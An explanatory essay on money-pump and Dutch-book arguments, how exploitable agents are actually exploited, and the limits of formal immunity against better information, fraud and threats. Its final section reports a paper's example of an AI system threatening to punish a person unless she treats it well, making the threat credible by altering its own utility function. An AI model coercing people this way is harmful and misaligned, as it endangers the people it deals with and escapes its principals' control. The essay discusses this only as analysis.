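# When Exploitable Agents Are Actually Exploited, and What Formal Immunity Protects Against

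## Money pumps, Dutch books and what "exploitable" means

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. Much of the field concerns whether an agent's preferences and degrees of belief are consistent. A well-known argument for consistency is that a clever trader could take money from an inconsistent agent. If the agent's preferences are inconsistent, the trader can use a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that together leave it with less than it could have kept for free. Inconsistent degrees of belief expose the agent to a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by its own degrees of belief but together lose it money however events turn out.

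Few people dispute the arithmetic of money pumps and Dutch books, but they disagree about what it implies for agents that trade and bet in the world. Philosophers mostly use the two constructions to argue about rationality. Some writers on AI have used them to predict that advanced AI systems will come to maximise expected utility, because a system that did anything else would be exploitable.

### A money pump, step by step

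An agent has cyclic preferences if it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose such an agent starts with A and will pay $1 to swap any option for one it prefers. The exploiter, meaning the party that offers the trades and profits from them, offers C in return for A and $1. The agent prefers C to A, so it agrees. The exploiter then offers B in return for C and another $1, and finally A in return for B and a third dollar. The agent now has A again but is $3 poorer. Its preferences have not changed, so the exploiter can repeat the same trades.

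A sensible person could easily have cyclic preferences. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes an academic in 1955 choosing among three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. For this academic, one step in rank outweighs $500, but two steps do not outweigh $1,000. A dean who knows this swaps the contracts one at a time, charging $20 per swap, and after three swaps the academic has the original contract back and is $60 poorer. Cycles can also come from the limits of perception. Gustafsson's other example is a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and so chooses the cup with less sugar in each case. But the drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three.

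The fee need not be $1, or even money. Gustafsson assumes only that an agent which prefers X to Y also prefers some slightly worse version of X to Y. The exploiter collects the difference between the two versions of X in whatever the agent cares about, since an agent with no interest in money does nothing irrational by giving it away. Gustafsson also requires the agent to know the whole set-up in advance, because losing to someone who knows more need not be a sign of irrationality. An agent with that knowledge can foresee the later trades and refuse one, which defeats the simple pump above but, in Gustafsson's view, not every version.

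### A Dutch book, step by step

Now take an agent whose beliefs are at fault. It will pay $0.60 for a bet that returns $1 if it rains tomorrow, and $0.60 for a bet that returns $1 if it does not. The exploiter sells it both bets for a total of $1.20. Exactly one of them will win, so the agent loses $0.20 whether or not it rains.

| | It rains | It does not rain |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the two bets | −$1.20 | −$1.20 |
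| Return on the rain bet | $1.00 | $0 |
| Return on the no-rain bet | $0 | $1.00 |
| Net result | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |

A smaller mismatch still produces a loss, though a smaller one. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a supplement to its entry on Bayesian epistemology, the agent pays $0.51 for each bet and loses two cents overall. Prices that are too low also lead to a loss. If the agent valued each bet at $0.40, the exploiter would buy both from the agent for $0.80 and collect $1. The exploiter can do this because the standard argument treats a degree of belief as a price at which the agent would either buy or sell.

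The agent's prices violate the laws of probability, which require that no probability is negative, that anything certain has probability 1, and that the probability of either of two incompatible events happening is the sum of their separate probabilities. Rain and no rain tomorrow are incompatible, and one of them is certain to happen, so the two prices should add up to $1. The Dutch book theorem generalizes this example. If an agent's betting prices violate the laws of probability, there is a set of bets at those prices that loses the agent money whatever happens.

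The Dutch book theorem alone gives nobody a reason to obey the laws of probability, because it leaves open that agents who obey them might be just as exposed. Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, compares the theorem alone to a warning that people who break some rule will eventually die, which is also true of people who keep it. The argument also needs the converse theorem, that no Dutch book exists against an agent whose betting prices obey the laws of probability. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved it independently in 1955.

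The converse holds because, at prices that obey the laws of probability, each bet has an expected value of zero by the agent's own probabilities, and so does any finite collection of such bets. A collection that lost money in every possible case would have an expected value below zero, so no such collection can exist.

The converse covers only a finite number of bets and beliefs held at a single time. An agent whose beliefs are coherent now can still revise them badly later. The favoured rule for revising beliefs is conditionalisation, which says that when an agent learns some fact E, its new probability for any claim should equal its old probability for that claim given E. If the agent follows another rule, an exploiter can guarantee a profit by placing some bets before the agent learns E and others afterwards. Formal immunity, which means having preferences and beliefs for which no money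 pump or Dutch book exists, therefore requires more than coherent probabilities at a single time.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's main entry on *Dutch Book Arguments*, "sure loss" has to mean a loss if the bets are in fact placed and settled. An agent doesn't lose money just by having inconsistent beliefs, and it can even profit from them. If the agent in the rain example had sold both bets instead of buying them, it would have taken in $1.20, paid out $1 and kept $0.20 whatever the weather.

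### Where the arguments came from

The British philosopher Frank Ramsey raised the idea only in passing, in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". His main objection to beliefs that break the laws of probability was that a person's choices would then depend on how the options were presented. He noted as a further consequence that a "cunning bettor" could profit from this. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti went further in *La prévision* (1937) and identified degrees of belief with betting prices. He called beliefs coherent if no Dutch book exists against them, a term still used today.

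Gustafsson traces the cyclic example to Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, who credited it to Norman Dalkey. Gustafsson is not sure they had a money pump in mind. They may have meant only that an agent with cyclic preferences would regret choosing any of the three options, since it would always prefer one of the others. The name "money pump" came from a 1965 work by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips.

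### The four axioms of expected utility

Modern writers use money pumps to argue for more than the irrationality of cyclic preferences. They want to show that a rational agent must be an expected utility maximiser. Such an agent chooses as if it scored each option by the sum of u(o) × p(o) over all possible outcomes and picked the option with the highest score. Here u(o) is the value, or utility, of an outcome o, and p(o) is its probability under that option. An even chance of something worth 10 or something worth 0 scores 5, so it beats a certain outcome worth 4.

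If an agent's preferences satisfy four axioms, it will choose among options with finitely many possible outcomes as if it calculated this sum, though it need not do so.

| Axiom | What it requires | Money-pump argument, according to Gustafsson |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. | Yes |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. | Yes |
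| Continuity | If A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and some other gamble between them is worse. | No, only something close to one |
| Independence | If A is better than B, then a gamble between A and C is better than a gamble between B and C at the same odds. | Yes |

Continuity is thus the exception. Hájek describes it as an axiom that theorists impose largely for mathematical convenience, so that utilities can be ordinary real numbers. This weakens the claim that the threat of exploitation alone leads to expected utility.

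Another difficulty is that the arguments depend on one another. Gustafsson's argument for transitivity assumes completeness, and his argument for independence assumes both. Both therefore depend on the argument for completeness, which is peculiar. Suppose an agent cannot compare an apple with an orange. It prefers neither, but it is not indifferent, because it still would not prefer the orange if the apple were slightly worse. If the agent starts with the apple, it may swap it for the orange, and may then swap the orange for the slightly worse apple. If it makes both swaps, it ends up with a worse apple than the one it could have kept.

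The agent's preferences allow the second swap but don't require it, and if the agent stops at the orange, the exploiter has only traded one piece of fruit for another. Gustafsson concedes that pumps of this kind are implausible as exploitation schemes. He still counts them as evidence of irrationality, because he thinks an agent should not be able to reach a bad result through a series of choices without making a mistake. That argument does not depend on the agent being likely to lose anything.

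### Irrationality, loss and safety

Discussions of exploitability tend to conflate three questions: whether the agent is irrational, whether it will lose anything, and whether repairing its preferences would keep it safe.

Philosophers have mostly used these arguments to show that an agent is irrational, and the more careful among them say they are not claiming that it is likely to be exploited. Gustafsson holds that there is no rational luck, meaning that whether an agent is rational cannot depend on the situation it happens to be in, so its chance of meeting an exploiter is irrelevant. He states outright that his argument against cyclic preferences is not meant to show that they are likely to have bad effects. Many defenders of Dutch book arguments take a similar line. According to Hájek, Brian Skyrms and Brad Armendt treat the bookie as a dramatic device and locate the real fault in the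 agent valuing the same thing in two different ways. If they are right, the agent has this fault even if no one ever offers it a bet.

An agent is formally exploitable if some money pump or Dutch book exists for its preferences or beliefs, even if no one ever offers it. It is actually exploited only if another party has made the offers and the agent has lost something by accepting them. Hájek compares formal exploitability to the possibility of dying painfully in Venice. Only people who go to Venice face that possibility, but this is hardly a reason to stay away. The decision should depend on how likely the bad outcome is and what one would give up to avoid it. He adds that most people are right to think there are no cunning bookies in their neighbourhood, and that they can refuse to bet in any case.

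An agent with consistent beliefs can still lose money to someone who knows more. The agent in the rain example could repair its beliefs by keeping its price for the bet on rain at $0.60 and lowering its price for the bet against rain to $0.40. No Dutch book would then exist against it. But if a seller who privately knows that tomorrow will be dry offers it the rain bet at $0.60, the agent considers the price fair, buys, and loses the full $0.60, three times what the Dutch book cost it before the repair. Hájek likewise notes that a bookie who knows how events will turn out can take money from a consistent agent in the actual circumstances, but not in every possible one. Only a loss in every possible circumstance counts against the agent's consistency.

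The repaired agent has been taken advantage of in the broad sense, which covers any means of making an agent lose or gain unfairly little, including deception, threats, better information and bargaining power. Formal immunity rules out only losses that are certain from the agent's own point of view. These are a narrow class of losses and not always the worst. As Hájek observes, losing a penny for certain is better than running a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars.

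The rest of this report addresses the second and third questions, which the theorems alone don't settle. Whether a formally exploitable agent loses anything depends on who is trying to exploit it, how it responds to their offers, and what the market allows. Whether removing its inconsistencies would protect it depends on how much of what agents lose to one another comes from inconsistency.

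## What has to be true before an exploiter can collect

Every money pump example includes an exploiter, but in practice someone has to be there to run the pump. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) argues that an agent gains nothing from immunity to purely hypothetical exploitation. For the threat to be real, other agents will probably have to know the exploitable preferences, some of them must want to profit, and those agents must be able to carry out the trades. In Bales's example, an AI system has exploitable preferences about a rare mineral, and only someone with access to the mineral can take advantage of them.

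The dean in Gustafsson's example of the three academic contracts meets all these conditions. The dean knows how the academic ranks the contracts, wants the $20 fees and has the authority to issue all three. A rival university with a single vacancy might know just as much, but it could sell the academic only one swap, and the academic would be pleased with the trade.

Knowledge of the agent's preferences may be the hardest of these conditions to meet. To run a money pump, an exploiter has to offer the options in the right order. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will refuse to trade A for B. Bales leaves open whether AI systems would be more exposed than people in this respect, since an adversary might get hold of a system's source code.

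Motive matters too, because the same inconsistency can make the agent money, as when the agent in the rain example sells its two bets instead of buying them. Hájek calls a set of bets with a sure gain a "Czech book" and points out that one could use it to argue, exactly parallel to the Dutch book argument, that agents ought to break the laws of probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his solution is to assume that agents accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. On that assumption, an agent with consistent beliefs would also take a sure gain if offered one, so inconsistency adds exposure to sure losses without adding access to sure gains.

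That repairs the argument about rationality, but the loss is still more likely than the gain only if the people proposing the bets want a profit and know which side of each bet to take.

### Packages, refusals and forced bets

The rain agent loses only if it judges each bet separately. If it considers both bets together, it can notice that it would pay $1.20 for a certain $1 and decline. Frederic Schick raised this objection in *Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps* (1986). The value of a set of things need not be the sum of the values of its members, so an agent can find every bet in a Dutch book acceptable and still reject the book.

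A person can reasonably value a package of bets differently from the sum of its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who has $4 and needs $2 for the bus. She might accept either of two $2 bets for the chance to win enough for a magazine, but she would not accept both, because if she lost both she would have to walk home. Defenders of the argument can reply that the bets should pay out in utility instead of money, so that their values add up. But a bookmaker cannot hand over utility, so an actual exploiter needs some good whose amount tracks the agent's utilities closely enough, and there may not be one.

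In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Rabinowicz considers Schick's objection decisive against bets that the exploiter offers all at once, because he thinks anyone with a little logical insight will see the loss and avoid it. He does not consider it decisive against trades and bets that come one after another.

An agent can also refuse to bet, and it often has reason to. Ramsey mentioned people's "reluctance to bother with trifles", which rules out very small stakes. Large stakes bring anxiety and further consequences, such as being unable to pay the rent, that the price of the bet does not reflect. The exploiter therefore has to offer stakes between these extremes, where the money involved is a reasonable guide to what the bet is worth to the agent.

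Some philosophers have tried to rule out refusal by imagining situations in which the agent has to bet. In a forced betting situation, the agent must post prices, and an opponent then decides the size of each bet and which side the agent takes. Jackson and Pargetter argued in 1976 that inconsistency is irrational in such a situation and that this verdict applies to agents in general. Even then the agent might not lose, because the opponent could choose the side that makes the agent money. Competitive betting adds the assumption that both parties are trying to gain as much as they can, so the agent could come out ahead only if the opponent made a mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a ruinous loss is certain only when the betting is both forced and competitive and the opponent plays optimally.

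Kennedy and Chihara (1979) also pointed out that, even when an agent is forced to bet, constructing the Dutch book may require knowing a very complicated logical truth, which the opponent may not know. Suppose an agent must post a price for a bet that pays $1 if some mathematical claim is true. It knows that the claim is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, but not which, so it is 50% confident and posts $0.50. The stricter versions of the laws of probability require a price of exactly $1 if the claim is true and exactly $0 if it is false. The agent is therefore formally exploitable, but only an opponent who knows whether the claim is true can collect.

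In the same case, an agent may protect itself better by posting a price that misrepresents its confidence, without changing its beliefs. Posting $0.50 against a well-informed opponent who can set any stake guarantees ruin, whereas posting $1 or $0 gives the agent a chance of hitting the correct price and losing nothing.

### Reasoning backwards from the last trade

The usual objection to the simple money pump is that the agent would foresee it. An agent with foresight knows the whole series of offers in advance, works out what it would do at the last one, and reasons back from there to the first. Decision theorists call this backward induction.

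In the simple pump, the exploiter offers C for A, then B for C, then A for B. Suppose only the last trade carries a fee and the series ends when the agent refuses an offer.

1. If the agent reached the third offer, it would be holding B. It prefers A to B even after paying the fee, so it would accept.
2. At the second offer, it would be holding C. It knows that taking B now would lead to A minus the fee. It prefers C to that, so it would refuse.
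3. At the first offer, it is holding A. It knows that if it takes C, it will stop there. It prefers C to A, so it accepts.

The agent makes one trade, ends up with something it likes better than what it had, and pays nothing. Rabinowicz shows that the result holds for cycles of any length, for any number of rounds, and with a fee on every trade. It holds because the agent correctly predicts where it will end up and accepts the first offer only if it prefers that outcome to keeping what it has. He also shows that such an agent always stops before it completes a circuit.

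By the 1990s many philosophers had concluded that only short-sighted agents could fall for a money pump. Edward McClennen argued this in 1990, and Rabinowicz agreed in 1995.

### An exploiter that keeps coming back

Rabinowicz changed his mind in 1997, when he found a pump that works on agents with foresight. He changed one feature of the standard version, having the exploiter repeat any refused offer at the next stage. The agent knows there are three stages, and what it ends up with depends only on how many trades it has accepted.

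| Trades accepted | What the agent ends up with |
|---|---|
| 0 | A |
| 1 | C |
| 2 | B |
| 3 | A, minus the fee |

The agent prefers each row of the table to the row above it. At the third stage it will accept whatever offer it faces, since the trade is an improvement and no more offers will follow. At the second stage it knows that it will trade once more whatever it does now, so refusing would only mean one trade fewer. It prefers the extra trade, so it accepts. The same reasoning applies at the first stage. Accepting leads to three trades and A minus the fee, and refusing leads to two trades and B. The agent prefers A minus the fee to B, so it accepts, and the exploiter collects.

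The agent never compares the bottom row with the top one. It could refuse three times and keep A for free, but it correctly predicts that it would not keep refusing. Foresight protected the agent in the standard pump because a refusal ended the offers, but it doesn't protect the agent from a persistent exploiter, who keeps making offers after a refusal.

The same device works with bets. Rabinowicz describes an agent that expects its own judgment to deteriorate. There is some claim, H, about which it may become unduly sceptical by tomorrow, perhaps because someone brainwashes it. The agent puts the chance of this at one in five. It thinks that H would still be 75% likely in that case, although by tomorrow it would think H only 50% likely. Today a bookmaker sells it two bets:

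- a $1 bet that pays $5 if the agent becomes sceptical
- a $15 bet that pays $20 if H is true, with a full refund if the agent does not become sceptical.

Both bets are fair by the agent's present beliefs. If the agent becomes sceptical, tomorrow the bookmaker offers to buy back the second bet for $10, a fair price by the agent's new beliefs.

| | Agent becomes sceptical | Agent does not |
|---|---|---|
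| First bet | +$4 | −$1 |
| Second bet | −$5 (bought at $15, sold back at $10) | $0 (refunded) |
| Net result | −$1 | −$1 |

An agent with foresight could refuse the first two bets if doing so would prevent tomorrow's offer. But suppose that, whatever the agent does today, the bookmaker will offer it $10 tomorrow for a promise to pay $20 if H is true. The agent knows that its sceptical future self will accept, so it gains nothing by refusing today's bets, and a small bonus on each bet is enough to make it take them all.

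This agent has good grounds for distrusting its future judgment, and it has seen the loss coming. Rabinowicz therefore denies that being exploitable in this way is enough to make an agent irrational. He concludes that falling for a set of bets offered all at once would prove that something was badly wrong with the agent, but that this hardly ever happens. A series of offers over time is a more realistic threat, even to an agent with foresight, but falling for it proves nothing by itself. This is awkward for anyone who wants to argue from exploitation to irrationality.

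### A simpler pump, and its practical demands

Backward induction requires the agent to predict what it would do at points it could reach only by making a mistake, and to assume that it would choose rationally there. That assumption is questionable, because after a mistake the agent might have reason to doubt its own rationality. The persistent pump depends on predictions of this kind. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) presents the Upfront Money Pump, which does not depend on them.

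The agent again starts with A and has the same cyclic preferences. This time the series ends as soon as the agent accepts an offer. The exploiter first invites the agent to pay a small fee and keep A. If the agent declines, the exploiter offers B for A. If it declines again, the exploiter offers C for A.

1. At the third offer, the agent would take C, which it prefers to A.
2. At the second offer, it would compare B with the C it expects to get by waiting. It prefers B, so it would take B.
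3. At the first offer, it compares A minus the fee with the B it expects to get by waiting. It prefers A minus the fee, so it pays.

The agent has paid to keep something it already had, in effect to avoid a later offer that it knows it would accept. At every point, the choice that backward induction recommends ends the series, so the agent never has to predict how it would behave after a mistake. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz need to assume only that the agent stays rational, and keeps trusting its own rationality, at points it can reach by choosing rationally.

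They also describe a ruinous version, in which the agent would always pay one cent more to have A instead of B, B instead of C, or C instead of A, however much it had already agreed to pay. The exploiter first asks for $1,000,000.02 to let the agent keep A. If the agent refuses, the next offer is B for $1,000,000.01, then C for $1,000,000.00, and so on down to C for one cent. Reasoning back from the last offer, the agent accepts the first and loses more than a million dollars.

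The logic is sound, but the scheme would be extremely hard to carry out in practice. The offers fall by a cent at a time, so there are just over 100 million of them. At one offer a second, the full series would last more than three years. The exploiter only has to make the first offer, but the agent has to believe that all the others would follow in exactly that order. The agent also has to be sure that the exploiter could deliver B and C, even though it never receives either, so the problem of the rare mineral applies here too. And having A rather than B has to be worth a cent to the agent when it is already down a million dollars.

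Gustafsson and Rabinowicz discuss two attempts by other philosophers to do without backward induction. Tom Dougherty's version gives the agent one unit each of A, B and C and lets it trade single units. The agent prefers to accept each trade whatever it does about the others. This requires that the goods come in interchangeable units and that the agent's desire for another unit not depend on how many it already has. John Cantwell's version gives the agent a choice in which every option leaves it paying for something it could have had for free. This may show that the agent is irrational, but it would be of little use to an exploiter, because the agent may end up better off than it started and it is not clear that anybody profits at its expense.

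### Agents that stick to a plan

An agent can avoid all of these pumps if it can make a plan and keep to it, which McClennen called resolute choice. A resolute agent looks at every outcome it could reach, picks one it finds acceptable, and follows the path to it. Facing the persistent exploiter, it might decide to make one trade and stop at C. When the exploiter offers B, it refuses, although it preferred B to C when it made the plan. According to McClennen, committing to the plan changes how the agent evaluates the later choices.

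A resolute agent does need to be able to pick an option. Rabinowicz distinguishes benign cycles from vicious ones. With a benign cycle, the agent can still say which options would be worth choosing if it had all of them. It may be content with any of A, B and C, and it will certainly reject A minus the fee when A is available for free. With a vicious cycle, the agent finds no option in the full set worth choosing, because it prefers something else to each one, so it has no plan to stick to.

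Rabinowicz accepts that resolute agents with benign cycles escape exploitation, but he denies that rationality requires resoluteness. He treats it as a form of self-control, which people have in different degrees and find harder to keep up over long periods. Whether a resolute agent keeps its money depends on whether its self-control lasts until the exploiter gives up, even if rationality doesn't require that self-control.

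Groups often lack unified control over their trades. Rabinowicz imagines a married couple who share their assets but trade separately. The wife prefers C to A and A to B, while the husband prefers B to C. An exploiter can sell the wife C in return for A, sell the husband B in return for C, and then sell the wife A in return for B, charging a fee each time. Neither spouse has cyclic preferences, and both may understand exactly what is happening. They lose money because neither can control what the other does.

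Agents with incomplete preferences have an easier defence: they can refuse any option worse than one they have already turned down. The agent in the fruit example risked trading its apple for an orange, and then the orange for a worse apple. If it follows this rule, it will keep the orange and refuse the worse apple, because it has already given up the better one.

If the agent's preferences are transitive, this rule never makes it pass up something it prefers. Suppose it turned down X, now holds Y, and is offered Z, which is worse than X. If Z were better than Y, X would be too, and the agent would have broken the rule when it accepted Y. Following the rule therefore takes a little memory but no willpower. An agent with cyclic preferences would also need willpower, because it would sometimes have to refuse an option it prefers to the one it holds.

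It is disputed whether this defeats the argument for completeness. According to Bales, Elliott Thornley has argued that no exploitability argument for completeness succeeds for advanced AI. Bales suspects that one does succeed for his own purpose, which is to model how such systems behave, not how they reach decisions. Both could be right, since an agent that holds the orange and always refuses the worse apple behaves from then on as if it preferred the orange. However its behaviour looks from outside, the rule keeps the agent from ending up with less than it could have kept.

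### What the exploiter is allowed to know

Others besides Gustafsson require that the agent know the whole set-up in advance. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz stipulate that the exploiter has no information that the agent lacks, so that ignorance cannot explain the loss. Rabinowicz also requires that the agent know the exploiter's plan, if the exploiter has a definite one. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, likewise imagines a cunning bettor who knows the agent's advertised odds but has no more information about the world than the agent has.

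An exploiter who wanted money would not accept any of these restrictions. The standard money pump works on an agent that doesn't know the plan but fails against one that knows it and can reason backwards, so the exploiter would keep the plan secret. Announcing it would require a more elaborate pump and would give the agent time to walk away, ask for advice or resolve not to trade. The pumps most informative about rationality are therefore among the hardest to carry out, and the easiest one works partly because the agent doesn't know the plan.

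Formal immunity still protects an agent against a pump when the exploiter's secret is its plan, as distinct from private knowledge about what the goods or bets are worth. Suppose the agent has stable, complete and transitive preferences and knows what it is swapping. Every trade it accepts leaves it with something it likes at least as much as what it gave up, so no series of trades can leave it with something it likes less than what it started with, even if it doesn't know which trades will be offered next.

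It offers no such protection if the exploiter knows more about the goods or the bets themselves. Logical knowledge doesn't fit clearly into either case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a person who is less than fully confident of Fermat's Last Theorem because she has not heard that anyone has proved it. If she sells a bet on the theorem for less than it pays, she is certain to lose. Under the strict version of the laws of probability, this counts as a Dutch book. But the buyer profits from having heard that the theorem was proved, which most people would call better information.

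### Losses without an exploiter

An agent can also lose out through a series of trades that nobody designed. Bales notes that external events may happen to present the options in a damaging order.

An agent with simple cyclic preferences can lose money repeatedly by chance. A tenant might prefer flat A to flat B, B to C, and C to A, and move whenever a preferred flat becomes free. Wherever the tenant lives, exactly one of the other two flats is preferable, so if vacancies come up at random, about half will prompt a move. Six vacancies will lead to three moves on average, which bring the tenant back to the first flat with three removal bills. The removal firms profit without exploiting anyone, since they neither planned the moves nor knew the tenant's preferences. Foresight would help the tenant little, because nobody announces the vacancies in advance.

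Dutch books are less likely to arise this way. They require particular bets at particular prices, and random offers to trade at the agent's own prices would be as likely to make it money as to cost it money.

Bales concludes that the possibility of natural losses justifies immunity only to the sequences that are likely to come up. An adversary, by contrast, could search for any weakness, however obscure. The case for removing every inconsistency therefore depends on adversaries who meet all the conditions already described.

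### Dutch books as a diagnosis

This discussion is irrelevant to defenders of Dutch book arguments who never meant to predict losses. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, grants that no clever bookmakers know his degrees of belief and can force him to bet, and that being open to a Dutch book is "not a real practical liability". He thinks this vulnerability indicates a defect in the beliefs themselves.

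Christensen argues that a degree of belief of two-thirds justifies regarding a bet at two-to-one odds as fair, other things being equal, even if the agent has good reasons not to take it. If someone who knows nothing about how the world is can work out how to use a set of odds to inflict a sure loss, there is something wrong with the odds. And if a single set of beliefs justifies those odds, there is something wrong with the beliefs. Nobody could take money from an agent that has beliefs and no preferences, but Christensen adds that it would still be making an error if it thought P more likely than "P or Q".

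Armendt treats the bookmaker as a dramatic device. The underlying fault, which he calls divided-mind inconsistency, is that the agent gives the same option two different values. The bookmaker makes this visible by selling the agent the option at the higher value and buying it back at the lower. Anyone who objects that there are no such bookmakers, Armendt says, is attacking the drama and not the situation it illustrates. He allows that the fault may be minor, and that rich rewards for being inconsistent could outweigh it.

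Not everyone accepts that a sure loss shows the agent values the same thing in two ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who doubts Fermat's Last Theorem has given a logical truth too low a probability, but need not be valuing anything in two ways. Beliefs also make a bet acceptable or unacceptable only in combination with preferences, so it is not obvious that the loss discredits the beliefs.

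The diagnostic reading answers the charge that Dutch book arguments make false predictions, because on that reading they make no predictions. This also limits how the arguments can be used. The claims that inconsistent agents will lose out to consistent ones, and that designers will remove inconsistencies from AI systems because they cause losses, both depend on the losses actually occurring. Christensen's argument would be just as good if they never did, so on the diagnostic reading, the reason to be consistent is not that consistency protects an agent from losses.

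If an agent values the same thing differently depending on how it is described, then its choice depends on who describes it, as Ramsey observed. A person who controls the description can steer the agent without building a complete Dutch book. Whether they can also make a certain profit depends on further facts about the market and the agent.

### An invented calculation

An agent's expected loss from an inconsistency depends on the chance that it meets an able and informed exploiter, and on how much the agent loses before it stops. The following figures are invented.

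Suppose an agent with cyclic preferences has a one in ten chance this year of dealing with somebody who wants to exploit it. One in ten such people knows its preferences, and half of those can supply the goods that the trades require. The agent's chance of meeting an informed and able exploiter is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005, or one in 200. If it meets one, suppose it lacks foresight, pays $1 per trade and goes round a three-trade cycle four times before it stops. It would then lose $12, so its expected loss for the year is 0.005 × $12 = $0.06.

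The table shows how the figure changes if the fee is higher or if every would-be exploiter knows the agent's preferences.

| Would-be exploiters who know the preferences | Fee of $1 per trade | Fee of $1,000 per trade |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten | $0.06 | $60 |
| All of them | $0.60 | $600 |

These amounts would be smaller if the agent learned from its first loss, and competition among exploiters could change the fee. If avoiding exploitation is its only reason to become consistent, an agent facing the first set of conditions should spend no more than six cents a year on doing so. An agent with the same preferences facing the last set could reasonably spend up to $600.

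## How agents with consistent preferences are still taken advantage of

Removing every inconsistency from an agent's preferences closes off one way of taking its money. Bales argues that this protects the agent less than it might seem, because people who take advantage of others seldom do it through the structure of their victims' preferences. Employers who exploit workers rely on economic power and, in extreme cases, on threats or violence. Fraudsters supply false information, skilled investors profit from understanding the market better than the people they trade with, and states back their demands with armies. All of these methods would work on an agent that satisfied every axiom of expected utility theory.

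An exploiter who finds no inconsistency can therefore switch to another method. Bales doesn't conclude that formal immunity is worthless, since some would-be exploiters may have no other method. In the invented calculation above, an agent with cyclic preferences stood to lose six cents a year. If two-thirds of the exploiters it might meet could take as much by fraud, making its preferences consistent would save it only two cents a year.

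One way to test the claim is to see what others can get from a consistent agent. Suppose an expected utility maximiser cares only about money and values every dollar equally. Its beliefs obey the laws of probability, and it revises them by conditionalisation.

### Better information and false information

An agent gives an event a probability of 0.5. Someone who knows the event will not happen offers the agent an even $100 bet that it will. The agent considers the bet fair, and if the other side adds a dollar to the prize, the agent prefers betting to not betting. It accepts and loses $100. Like the repaired agent in the rain example, it loses because the other side has better information, not because of a Dutch book. If the other side knows the outcomes of ten such events, it can take $1,000 from the agent even though the agent's beliefs are coherent throughout.

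False information can be worse, because a fraudster can exploit the agent's own rule for revising its beliefs. Suppose a painting is worth $1,000 if it is genuine and nothing if it is fake, and the agent thinks the two are equally likely, so it would pay up to $500. The seller then produces a certificate. The agent believes that 90% of genuine paintings come with certificates and only 10% of fakes do, so it raises its probability that the painting is genuine to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. It buys the painting for $800, expecting to make $100. But the certificate is forged and the painting is fake, so the agent loses $800 even though it revised its beliefs exactly as conditionalisation requires.

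If the agent had known that 60% of fakes come with certificates, its probability that the item was genuine after seeing the certificate would have been 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.6, and it would have refused to pay more than $600.

An agent can also protect itself by treating an offer as evidence. Suppose it believes that 30% of the people who propose even bets know the outcome and always take the winning side, while the other 70% choose a side at random. Someone offers to bet against the event.

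- If the event is going to happen, only an uninformed person would make this offer, and the chance of that is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.
- If it is not going to happen, the chance is 0.35 + 0.3 = 0.65.

The agent's probability for the event falls from 0.5 to 0.35. Accepting the bet would now cost it $30 on average, so it refuses.

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information trade and common knowledge*, proved the no-trade theorem. It applies to traders who dislike risk and have already made every trade that would benefit them all. Some of them then receive private information. If it is common knowledge that everyone is willing to make a further trade (everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on), that trade cannot change what anyone holds.

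In a simple bet, one side's gain is the other side's loss, so two traders who started with the same probabilities cannot both expect to profit across all the situations in which both would agree to bet. A trader who realises this will take the other's willingness to bet as bad news. The test agent is risk-neutral, but according to *learning and belief based trade*, Kreps (1977) and Tirole (1982) extended the result to markets of risk-neutral traders who correctly infer information from prices.

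Morris, in *Trade and Information*, distinguishes a common prior, where traders start with the same probabilities, from concordant beliefs, where they need only agree on how to interpret signals. The painting fraud violates even this weaker condition, because the forger knows that certificates often accompany fakes, while the buyer thinks they rarely do.

The defence also rules out some beneficial trades. The theorem assumes that none remain, but someone who needs a car or insurance would go without if they refused every offer from a better-informed seller. The agent therefore needs to know how often the people making a given offer are informed. In the betting example, suppose the other side raises the prize to $110 against the agent's $100. The agent should accept if it thinks fewer than one in 21 of the people making such offers know the outcome. If it accepts because it has underestimated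 that share, it will lose money on average, even if its beliefs are coherent.

### Threats

Suppose somebody demands $40 from an agent that believes it has a 50% chance of losing $100 if it refuses. Refusing would cost it $50 on average, so paying maximises its expected money. Ten such demands would cost it $400, even though paying was the best choice available each time.

A threatened agent should first ask what reason it has to believe the threat. Carrying out a threat usually has some downside for the threatener, who may have nothing left to gain once the victim has refused. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AI system that threatens to punish a person called Alice unless she treats it well. If Alice knows that punishing her would not be in the system's interest, she can ignore the threat.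 The system can make the threat believable by visibly changing its utility function so that it dislikes breaking its word. A threatener that has a reputation to protect or enjoys revenge can be believable for similar reasons.

A victim can use the same device. Miller and his co-authors describe a system that gives itself an enormous dislike of giving in to blackmail, and does so in a way that convinces potential blackmailers. They list three conditions that would usually have to hold before a system would want to change its utility function:

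- It expects to do better by the standards of its old utility function.
- It cares how other agents will treat it.
- Other agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

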